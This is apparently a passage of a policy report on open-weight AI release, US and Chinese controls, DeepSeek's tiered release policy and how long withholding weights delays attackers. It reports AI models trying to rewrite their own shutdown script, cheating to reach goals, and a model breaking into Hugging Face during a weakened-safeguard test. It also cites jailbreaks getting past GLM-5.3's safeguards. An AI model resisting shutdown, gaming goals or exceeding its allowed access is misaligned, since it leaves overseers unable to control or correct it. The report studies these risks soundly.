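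The best reason to ignore a model's origin is that the dangers do not depend on it. An American model had attacked Hugging Face, and a Chinese one had helped with the investigation. Chatham House cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach its goal. Using the same test for all models would also be harder to dismiss as protectionism. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* is tougher on China but also calls for published tests and common standards before any restrictions, arguing that a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

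Testing can be fast. The British and American institutes published their results for Kimi K3 a week after its announcement. According to the essay, written by a former State Department official, the American institute also tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the Commerce Department then held back the results for months. The essay estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

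The proposal has a serious gap because it puts pressure on companies that want American customers but doesn't stop attackers from using unapproved models. If Moonshot published a model that had failed the test, American cloud companies would have to drop it, but people elsewhere could still download it. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate against biological weapons because they would threaten China too. Testing before release also depends on the developer leaving time for it, as Moonshot did with its 11-day delay. There would be no time to test a model if the company published its weights on the first day.

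Testing can be dangerous. OpenAI deliberately weakened its models' safeguards for an evaluation, and the models broke into Hugging Face during it. A thorough testing programme would have to run many such evaluations, so testers would need better isolation than OpenAI had in July.

### The August framework and what followed

In August the White House completed the voluntary framework that Trump's June order had called for. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, but that it contains an explicit statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. Without the text, outsiders cannot check how the framework treats open models before release.

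Several experts, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, thought the framework would help Chinese developers, who produce many of the best open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, replied in effect that a voluntary agreement with developers was never going to control Kimi K3, and that any limits on the use of Chinese models would have to come from elsewhere. Since American companies can decline to submit their closed models for review, the framework gives open models a smaller advantage than a compulsory system would.

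The other measures stalled. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report, the administration backed off for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley and focused on making American models more competitive. Industry officials did not expect tough measures before President Xi Jinping's visit in September. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, as Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The government was relying instead on limits on its own purchasing, while Anthropic made its models harder to copy.

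In November, the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described a plan to make companies say on their websites whether they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped that publicity would discourage companies from using Chinese models without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

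On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee released a joint report. It found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. The chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. A company can replace a model without replacing hardware, but it first has to know where the model is running. The committees' main recommendations were to build an American alternative, find out which models are in use, share information about threats, penalise illicit copying, and agree on lasting rules with allies.

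The most forceful action was a rule on chips, which the Commerce Department announced on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from training models in data centres abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule tightens controls on exports to data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using advanced chips in Thailand. Commerce issued the rule without first asking for public comment, under the same 2018 law it had cited against Anthropic in June.

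This approach targets the next model and does not restrict existing weights. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies, that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad. Z.AI nevertheless released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model, four days after the chip rule took effect.

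## DeepSeek's release policy and China's draft export controls

On 3 December 2026, while officials in Washington were looking for ways to slow Chinese open-weight models, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek put a 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website. DeepSeek promised to keep publishing weights, but if a model matches the best closed models in any of four dangerous areas, it will withhold the weights unless it can document a margin of safety. Seven weeks earlier, the Chinese government had proposed export controls on AI, with lighter treatment for open releases.

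The document soon disappeared from the company's transparency page. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December that it was missing, gave no explanation, and relied on copies that social media users had saved. A day later, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) still described the policy as current. DeepSeek may therefore have taken down the document without abandoning the policy.

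### One model, two approvals

DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloads, mostly under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Its release policy requires separate approval for each, because the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers do not apply to downloaded weights.

DeepSeek assesses every model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In the first two, the main worry is that a model could help people carry out attacks they could not otherwise manage. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to influence large numbers of people, or a few decision-makers with great power. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. This area covers models that copy or improve themselves, resist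 changes to their goals, or seek power.

In each area, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release make the risk acceptable. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model able to deceive people may have no tendency to do so. This distinction matters most for loss of control. A low tendency to cause harm is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, since attackers can retrain published weights.

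A recent evaluation shows why the form of release matters. DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to test its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent of the time with them. Using the figure for the hosted model, which has the safeguards, to approve a release of the weights would have understated the rate by more than two-thirds.

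These attempts took place in an artificial test, so the rates do not predict how often a model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. But the difference between 12 and 40 per cent is some evidence that publishing weights can increase the risk of losing control. Tse and colleagues had left that risk out of their framework for lack of such evidence.

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will repeat its tests in all four areas with the service's filters switched off. According to 赵, this approximates the model as outsiders receive it. The test is weaker than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss because it leaves the model's own refusals in place.

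### The three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open models, which anyone can download, and the leading closed models, which users can reach only through a service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company makes this comparison separately in each area and does not use an overall ranking. A model that is mediocre in general could still be among the best at hacking.

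The fullest account of the conditions comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The table combines it with other reports.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment, including the test without filters |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
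| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show by a red-line analysis that the remaining risk is below the red line by a documented margin, and get the committee's approval |

The strictest tier a model receives in any area governs its release. If a model is L1 in three areas and L3 in cyberattacks, DeepSeek has to meet the L3 conditions before it publishes the weights. For L2 models, DeepSeek will prioritize safeguards that still work after release, which rules out relying on filters that run on its own servers.

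A red line is a level of risk that the company should not accept. DeepSeek has five red lines across the four areas, based on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each depends on where people will use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible.

At L1, DeepSeek mostly follows the rule *compare with what is already available*. It releases a model weaker than existing open ones unless the ordinary assessment finds a problem. At L3 the presumption reverses, and DeepSeek, which is known for publishing its best work, follows the rule *withhold unless safety is shown*. It keeps the weights private unless it can show a margin of safety, so it does not publish them if the analysis is inconclusive.

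L2 is harder to classify. DeepSeek must carry out the red-line analysis, but the reported conditions do not include a documented margin. The committee could presumably approve an L2 model even if the analysis left some doubt, which it could not do for an L3 model.

The L3 rule may not affect DeepSeek's next release. Kimi K3, which ranked between GLM-5.2 and the leading closed models in July's hacking tests, would have been L2 under this policy. Still, 观察者网 reported that many developers took the announcement as a sign that DeepSeek might stop publishing its models. If DeepSeek does reach L3 in some area, users who want to run its models themselves may be limited to older or less risky ones.

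DeepSeek will not release a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), the company can pause the release, switch to another version, or remove the dangerous ability. Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced plans to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, for similar reasons. As with Mythos, this might make the models worse at ordinary programming.

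### How a model can change tier without changing

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, but invented scores can illustrate the tiers. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model scoring 55 is L1, one scoring 70 is L2, and one scoring 82 is L3. A rival then publishes the weights of a model scoring 72, and later a closed developer launches one scoring 90.

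| Score of DeepSeek's model | At the start (open 60, closed 80) | After the rival's open model (open 72, closed 80) | After the new closed model (open 72, closed 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1 | L1 | L1 |
| 70 | L2 | L1 | L1 |
| 82 | L3 | L3 | L2 |

The model that scores 70 falls from L2 to L1 as soon as the rival publishes. DeepSeek can then release it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although the model's capabilities have not changed. The model that scores 82 falls to L2 when the closed model launches, even though that launch makes no new weights available.

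One reply is that the added risk of the 70-point model has fallen. An attacker looking for the best free hacking tool will download the rival's model, so DeepSeek would protect few people by withholding its own, and would deprive researchers and defenders of a useful model. OpenAI reasoned similarly when new Chinese models appeared during its tests of gpt-oss.

DeepSeek's version of the rule also limits the gradual rise in total risk. An L1 model is by definition weaker than the strongest open model, so however many DeepSeek publishes, the highest score among open models stays at 72. That score rises only when someone publishes a model at L2 or L3, or when a developer with looser rules publishes a stronger model. If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy, any model that set a new record would first have to go through a red-line analysis. As things are, the least cautious developer can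 lower the tier of everyone else's models by publishing a stronger one.

The reply is weaker where two models have different strengths. Suppose the scores are percentages of tasks solved, and DeepSeek's 70-point model can solve a quarter of the 28 tasks in 100 that the rival's model fails. Someone with both models could then solve 79 tasks, almost as many as the best closed model at the start. DeepSeek's model might also be smaller and run on cheaper hardware, so more people could use the same abilities. In either case, its marginal risk has fallen but is not zero.

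A fixed red line would limit the drift if it applied to every tier. Suppose the red line is at 68. DeepSeek first analyses the 70-point model because it is L2, finds that it crosses the line, and keeps the weights private. After the rival's release, the model is L1 and the policy no longer requires that analysis, so the red line no longer applies just when the comparison has become more lenient.

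DeepSeek could still refuse to publish. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record severity, likelihood, uncertainty, and both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to risk. An assessor could use the cumulative figure to object to an L1 release, but the policy does not tie that figure to a tier, so the objection would depend on the assessor's judgement.

For models more capable than existing open-weight ones, DeepSeek's policy is stricter than that of Thinking Machines, which relied mainly on comparison with other models for Inkling. For weaker models, DeepSeek's policy is more lenient than that of OpenAI, which applied its fixed standard first.

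A fixed line also has a drawback. With a 72-point model already in circulation, a developer that withholds every model above 68 gives up the benefits of publication for very little protection. The developer could reduce this problem by raising the line when defences improve, for example after software companies have fixed the flaws such models can find. But raising it because a rival has published would bring back the drift.

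The comparison also depends on how the models are tested. Testing Anthropic's Fable through the public service, for example, will underestimate the model behind the filters. If DeepSeek set the upper threshold this way, it would place more of its own models in L3, which errs on the side of caution. Refusals in DeepSeek's own model have the opposite effect. A model that can solve 70 per cent of the tasks but refuses a fifth of those scores 56 and is placed in L1. A user who trains away the refusals then has a model that should have been in L2.

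### A committee inside the company

DeepSeek's own staff make these judgements. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. The committee must approve any L2 or L3 weights before they are published. It also supervises the policy and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

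DeepSeek says the teams that evaluate a model will be independent of those that manage its release. This protection is useful in a system that depends on judgement, because an evaluator under pressure to meet a launch date could test a model half-heartedly and place it in a lower tier. But the committee that hears the results includes people responsible for products, who may want to publish a model to win users, or to keep a strong one on DeepSeek's servers and charge for it.

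DeepSeek will publish a model card with each release, describing the model's design, training data, licence and known limits. In the card, it must also confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, and give its reasons for the release. But it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, so outsiders would not be able to check how close the model came to the red line.

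程 considers measuring that margin an unsolved problem for the whole industry. 刘 questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, a conflict DeepSeek has not yet faced in public.

The policy gives DeepSeek little control once weights are public. DeepSeek will follow research and press coverage of its models and accept reports of problems. It also says its licences and terms of use will cover the harms it has identified. The MIT licence does not restrict harmful uses, so DeepSeek would have to put such restrictions in separate terms, which criminals would ignore.

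### What China's draft export controls would cover

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

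China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must already register in advance any exports of technologies listed in the draft, until a final list takes effect.

The table compares the draft with the two American measures that came closest to controlling models as exports.

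| How a model reaches a foreign user | US rule of January 2025 | US order of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Not covered | Licence required for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not covered |
| A private copy of the weights | Licence required for the most advanced closed models | Licence required for the same two models | Covered if the model is restricted |
| Newly published weights | No licence | Did not arise | Simplified licensing |
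| Weights already public | No licence | Did not arise | Exempt |

Unlike the American order of June, the Chinese draft does not restrict the use of models over the internet, so a Chinese company could serve customers around the world from its own data centres. The company would need permission to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, where it would have less control over the weights.

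The draft rules are least clear about newly published weights. The exemption for public technology protects people who copy or build on models that DeepSeek has already released, but an unreleased model is not yet public. The provision for simplified licensing suggests that a developer would need some form of permission before publishing a restricted model for the first time. If so, Beijing could refuse permission before the weights were out. The United States has never required such permission from its own developers.

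The power this would give officials depends on the licensing procedure. A licence issued automatically within days would mainly give the government advance notice of a release. A review with no deadline could delay a model for months, and a developer might avoid review by publishing only models outside the list. A broad list could therefore affect what Chinese companies publish even if officials never refused an application.

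### Openness and control in Beijing's policy

The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle in Chinese technology policy. China's leaders loosen rules to encourage growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and reassert control when they feel strong. According to the paper, DeepSeek's success had restored some of their confidence by mid-2025 and brought the cycle to a turning point.

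The October draft only partly fits the prediction. It adds controls after Chinese open-weight models became popular abroad, as the cycle would suggest, but it also protects the open releases that made them popular. Beijing seems to be pursuing both growth and control by letting published models circulate while restricting the private transfer of selected technology. This would make sense if the government wants foreign companies to build on Chinese models without helping foreign rivals make better ones, though the ministry did not give this reason.

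Neither aim is the same as keeping dangerous weights private. The draft exempts any model that is already public, however dangerous it turns out to be. China's existing review of models focuses on political content, so developers still largely make the decisions about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This makes DeepSeek's policy more important than a company document would usually be.

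The policy and the draft would have similar effects on the most capable models. DeepSeek would keep an L3 model's weights private unless it could show a safety margin, and the draft would let foreigners use the model through the company's service. China would then have a leading model that the world could use but not download, much as the United States has with Fable.

### What prompted the policy

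DeepSeek says it wants to manage the risks of publication while preserving the benefits. It does not regard openness itself as a risk. The dangers it cites are easier attacks and a developer's limited control over published weights. Both already existed when DeepSeek published its earlier models, so they do not explain why it acted in December 2026.

Concordia AI's influence is better documented. Its framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory is the reference for DeepSeek's red lines, and its evaluation of V4-Pro appeared eight days before the policy. The shutdown result may have strengthened the case for testing without filters. But DeepSeek probably needed more than eight days to write a policy and set up a committee. Because DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, it may have seen the findings before they were published, or an earlier decision may have led to both the evaluation and the policy.

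Chinese reports also connect the policy with events at American companies. In November, OpenAI described how it had paused training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. 程 adds that both companies announced further steps to slow down two days before DeepSeek published. Those announcements came too late to have caused the policy, but they may have affected its timing. The measures by Alibaba and Tencent suggest that Chinese developers were responding to a shared concern about hacking, but nobody has shown that they coordinated.

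European law may also have influenced the policy. DeepSeek uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and its four areas closely match the four dangers in the EU's Code of Practice, except that it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission had gained the power to fine developers in August. But DeepSeek could have taken the categories from Concordia's framework instead, and the policy alone would not satisfy the AI Act. ChinaTechNews warns that organisations subject to the Act may still need to run their own tests before using the downloaded weights in high-risk applications.

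The case for pressure from Washington is weaker. A published safety policy might make DeepSeek look more responsible to foreign customers, but it would not address American complaints about copying, insecure code or dependence on Chinese suppliers.

No report describes Beijing instructing DeepSeek to adopt the policy, but it might have encouraged it, since a company with documented risk assessments would find it easier to apply for an export licence. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to keep its strongest models on its own servers, because rival hosts can sell access to any model it publishes under the MIT licence. But it could have stopped publishing its best weights without adopting a safety policy.

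## How much time withholding weights buys

DeepSeek, in its conditions for its strongest models, and Anthropic, in its handling of Mythos, both assume that keeping weights private delays attackers. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best public closed ones by roughly three to seven months, depending on the measure, so a leading developer that withholds its weights can expect about that long before someone else releases an equivalent open-weight model. The value of the delay depends on who has to wait and what defenders do in the meantime.

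### Who has to wait

A state hacking unit that cannot download a model may steal it, distill it, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital has few of these options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a welfare model around this difference. A developer has finished an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated attackers can look for substitutes, but opportunistic attackers mostly cannot, so their number depends on how easily the public can get the model. Defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software.

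The developer can keep access controlled, give selected defenders the model before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Commey scores each policy by adding up its benefits over time, then subtracting the harm and a one-time penalty for weights that nobody can take back.

The central formula measures how much use a group gets from a capability when it has to find a substitute:

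A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Here λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The discount rate, ρ, makes later access count for less. A group with access from the first day would score 1/ρ.

Commey's illustrative values are 0.35 for ρ, 0.95 for the attackers' λ and 0.70 for the defenders' λ. With these values, attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. Immediate access would be worth 2.86 discounted years to either group. Restriction reduces that to 2.09 for attackers and 1.90 for defenders, so the defenders it is meant to protect lose more (0.95) than the attackers it is aimed at (0.77).

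The main result is that withholding weights delays defenders longer than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. The effect reverses when defenders are faster. If attackers needed five years on average to find a substitute and defenders needed eight months, withholding weights would delay attackers more than three times as long as defenders.

Publication is not necessarily better even when attackers are faster. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so restriction stops most of them for as long as it lasts. Safeguards on published weights also deter some. With Commey's baseline values, early access for defenders followed by publication scores best, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Controlled access comes third and nearly unrestricted publication last.

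Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and nearly unrestricted publication in 7 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges of values, controlled access rose to 32 per cent and publication with safeguards fell to 33 per cent.

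The welfare model assumes that the developer keeps to its announced policy, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that each group's chance of finding one stays constant and does not depend on whether the other group has found one. That independence is doubtful, because attackers and defenders could both download Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the day it was published. Any difference between them came from how quickly each could put it to use. Commey also tested this case and found that publishing immediately was better than giving defenders early access only if defenders were faster than attackers.

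Another assumption that favours openness is Commey's estimate that controlled access has 18 per cent of the reach of open weights. That figure may be right for a programme limited to invited partners, but anyone with an account can use Claude Fable. For most work, the hosted version reaches far more people than the figure implies, although its filters block many of the security tasks that defenders need to do.

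### Letting defenders move first

In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a developer chooses how many weeks defenders have a new AI model before attackers get it. The two sides then race over each software flaw. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it.

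Landolt and colleagues estimated how likely attackers and defenders are to complete each step of their work in a given week. An attacker with Claude Mythos Preview has a 31 per cent weekly chance of finding a flaw and then a 26 per cent weekly chance of turning it into an exploit. Together, the two steps take about seven weeks on average. A defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks on average, so the defender ships first.

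This is why, in their calculations, giving everyone a better model does not help defenders. As both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders ended up hardly better off. Withholding the model from both sides does not give defenders an advantage either. The best policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive use.

That figure is less exact than it looks. It assumes two flaws, and with one flaw the best window is 12 weeks. It also depends on an assumed penalty for delay and on weekly chances estimated by language models playing security experts. Most importantly, the attackers in this game stay a generation behind until the developer chooses to end the window. A 168-day window starting in April 2026 would have lasted until at least mid-September, but Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in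 *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that it could also build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards at least 64 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Commey includes this risk by calculating the chance that selected defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. With the baseline values, defenders need just under five months on average. They finish in time in 42 per cent of cases with a three-month window, 60 per cent with a six-month window and 70 per cent with a one-year window. A longer window can't raise this above 72 per cent, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

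### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure the gap between open and closed models is to find the first closed model that reached an open model's score. Raschka did this on 3 December with a general index of ability (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, matched a score that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

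Others have measured different abilities. The research group Epoch AI uses its own general index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

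| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | 93 days; 177 for the best American model |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on isolated hacking tasks. In long simulated attacks, it matched only a model nearly seven months older. The gap can also be wider in fields that developers have neglected. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

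The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The lag will fall again with the next strong release, so a single measurement is weak evidence of the trend. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's range for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

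An open model can also be only a few months behind and still be much weaker, if the leading model has recently made a large jump. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind the first closed model to match its score of 51. But Fable 5 had just scored 60.

Open models do not seem to have taken long to catch up after large jumps in closed models' capabilities. AISI had warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.

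These lags give a rough upper limit on how much time one developer gains by withholding a model. For a developer behind the leaders, the limit may be zero. Ergo scored 323 when Amazon published it on 1 December, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had already been available for almost four weeks. By this index, Amazon would have gained no time by keeping Ergo private.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

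In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had an unusually clear reason to want time. In a joint statement on 5 December, they disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected methods because programmers cannot repair them with an ordinary patch.

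The companies said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers and based on different mathematics. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and strengthened safeguards meant to stop models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

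They had told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, also quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main older methods.

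In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a common cipher. Neither affected a system in use, so publication helped cryptographers without exposing anyone. The July and December cases differed in whether people depended on the methods. Software researchers similarly delay publishing a flaw until there is a patch.

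Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems earlier. They had expected this to take several years. Adding Raschka's lags to 3 December gives 6 March 2027 for the best open-weight model and 29 May for the best American open-weight model. If the companies finish on 30 June, they will be almost four months later than the first date and a month later than the second.

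Open models probably won't find the weaknesses as early as March, because the models that found them were unreleased and Raschka's lags start only when a closed model becomes public. He warns that developers may reach the same scores earlier in private. If a closed model of the same ability became public on 1 March 2027, an open one would follow on 2 June at the shorter lag, or on 25 August at the longer one.

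Other considerations point to an earlier date. The discoveries happened some time before 3 December, so the wait had already begun. Other researchers now know there is something to find, and an expert team might find it with a weaker model. An attacker does not need an open model, since a foreign laboratory could make the same discovery with a private one. The companies acknowledged this when they noted that American laboratories are not the only ones. However, a model could match the general index and still lack the necessary mathematical skill.

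This case favours withholding because post-quantum replacements already exist, and every month of secrecy lets more organisations switch to them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), pointed out in July that the move to post-quantum methods was already under way, and thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking cryptography.

Delay does less for information that has already been copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. The companies have not said whether the new weaknesses allow decryption. If they do, switching in June will not protect a message that someone copied in January. A few months' delay is useful for a password that will soon change, but hardly matters for medical records that should stay private for decades.

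### When defenders do not use the time

A head start protects users only once fixes reach their machines. During Project Glasswing, some maintainers could not quickly patch the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the next delay, between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped in Firefox. For about $1,000 each, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. If a user simply loaded a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords.

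Mythos Preview could already exploit flaws whose fixes had not reached every user, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. The useful part of a 93-day lead is the time left after defenders have found and repaired a flaw, then tested and delivered the fix. At the average speeds Landolt and colleagues assumed, patching takes ten weeks and full installation another nine, or about 133 days in total. A defender working at those speeds would have shipped the patch within the 93 days, but fewer than half of the users would have installed it by then.

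The organisations slowest to adapt are often the ones people most depend on. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they singled out hospitals and water treatment plants. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, says that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

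When defenders are slow, there is reason to delay release longer, but also to spend less effort on secrecy and more on repairs. Extending the delay from three months to six will not protect a hospital that needs two years to replace its software, but money, staff and automatic updates might. Commey suggests tying a defender-first release to results, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, rather than to a date. This would stop a developer from declaring success just because a date had passed, though it could also let the developer postpone publication indefinitely.

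### When one developer acts alone

The opposite worry is that restriction mainly holds back a developer's own users. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding the weights does not reduce what that state can do, but it may leave defenders with weaker tools. The signatories of July's industry letter made a similar argument when they asked that defenders have models as capable as the attackers'.

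Some evidence suggests that ordinary organisations find substitutes hard to use. In a developer survey, Mozilla found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and attributed the gap more to poor tools than to poor models. A state can also buy the chips to run Kimi K3 more easily than a clinic can. Both facts support the assumption that attackers get a working substitute sooner than ordinary organisations do. But neither is a measurement of attackers, and Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured how long either group takes.

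Defenders also lose less than it first appears. Most can use the closed model through its developer's service, and can download an open equivalent when one arrives. Defenders lose most when hosted access does not suit them, as with Hugging Face's investigators in July or organisations that cannot send their data elsewhere.

Withholding also keeps stopping unskilled attackers until someone else publishes an equivalent model. That benefit does not depend on how fast states move, and it is the best reason for a leading developer to withhold a dangerous model even without an agreement with its rivals. The reason weakens once an equivalent open model is easy to run. After that, withholding mostly protects the developer's revenue, and Commey warns that this motive can lead a company to restrict a model for longer than the public interest requires. A company that profits from wide adoption has an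 incentive to publish too early.

### Why biology is different

All of these calculations depend on how fast defenders can work. In software, a defence usually takes weeks or months. In biology, as Amodei argued in July, producing and distributing a defence against a new virus could take years.

Under Commey's formula, a six-month window succeeds 60 per cent of the time if a defence takes five months on average and attackers need about a year to find a substitute. If the defence takes three years instead, the same window succeeds 12 per cent of the time. Extending the window to one year raises this to 19 per cent, and unlimited restriction by one developer raises it only to 26. If every route to a substitute were harder, so that attackers needed ten years, unlimited restriction would succeed 77 per cent of the time.

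So a developer gains little by giving vaccine researchers a dangerous biological model six months before everyone else. Delay still has some value, because it postpones an attack even if no defence is ready when it ends. But lasting protection would require other developers to withhold similar models for years, or to leave the dangerous knowledge out of them. The lag also may not be three to seven months, because AISI measured only hacking and cautioned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

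## Do these changes amount to securitising AI development?

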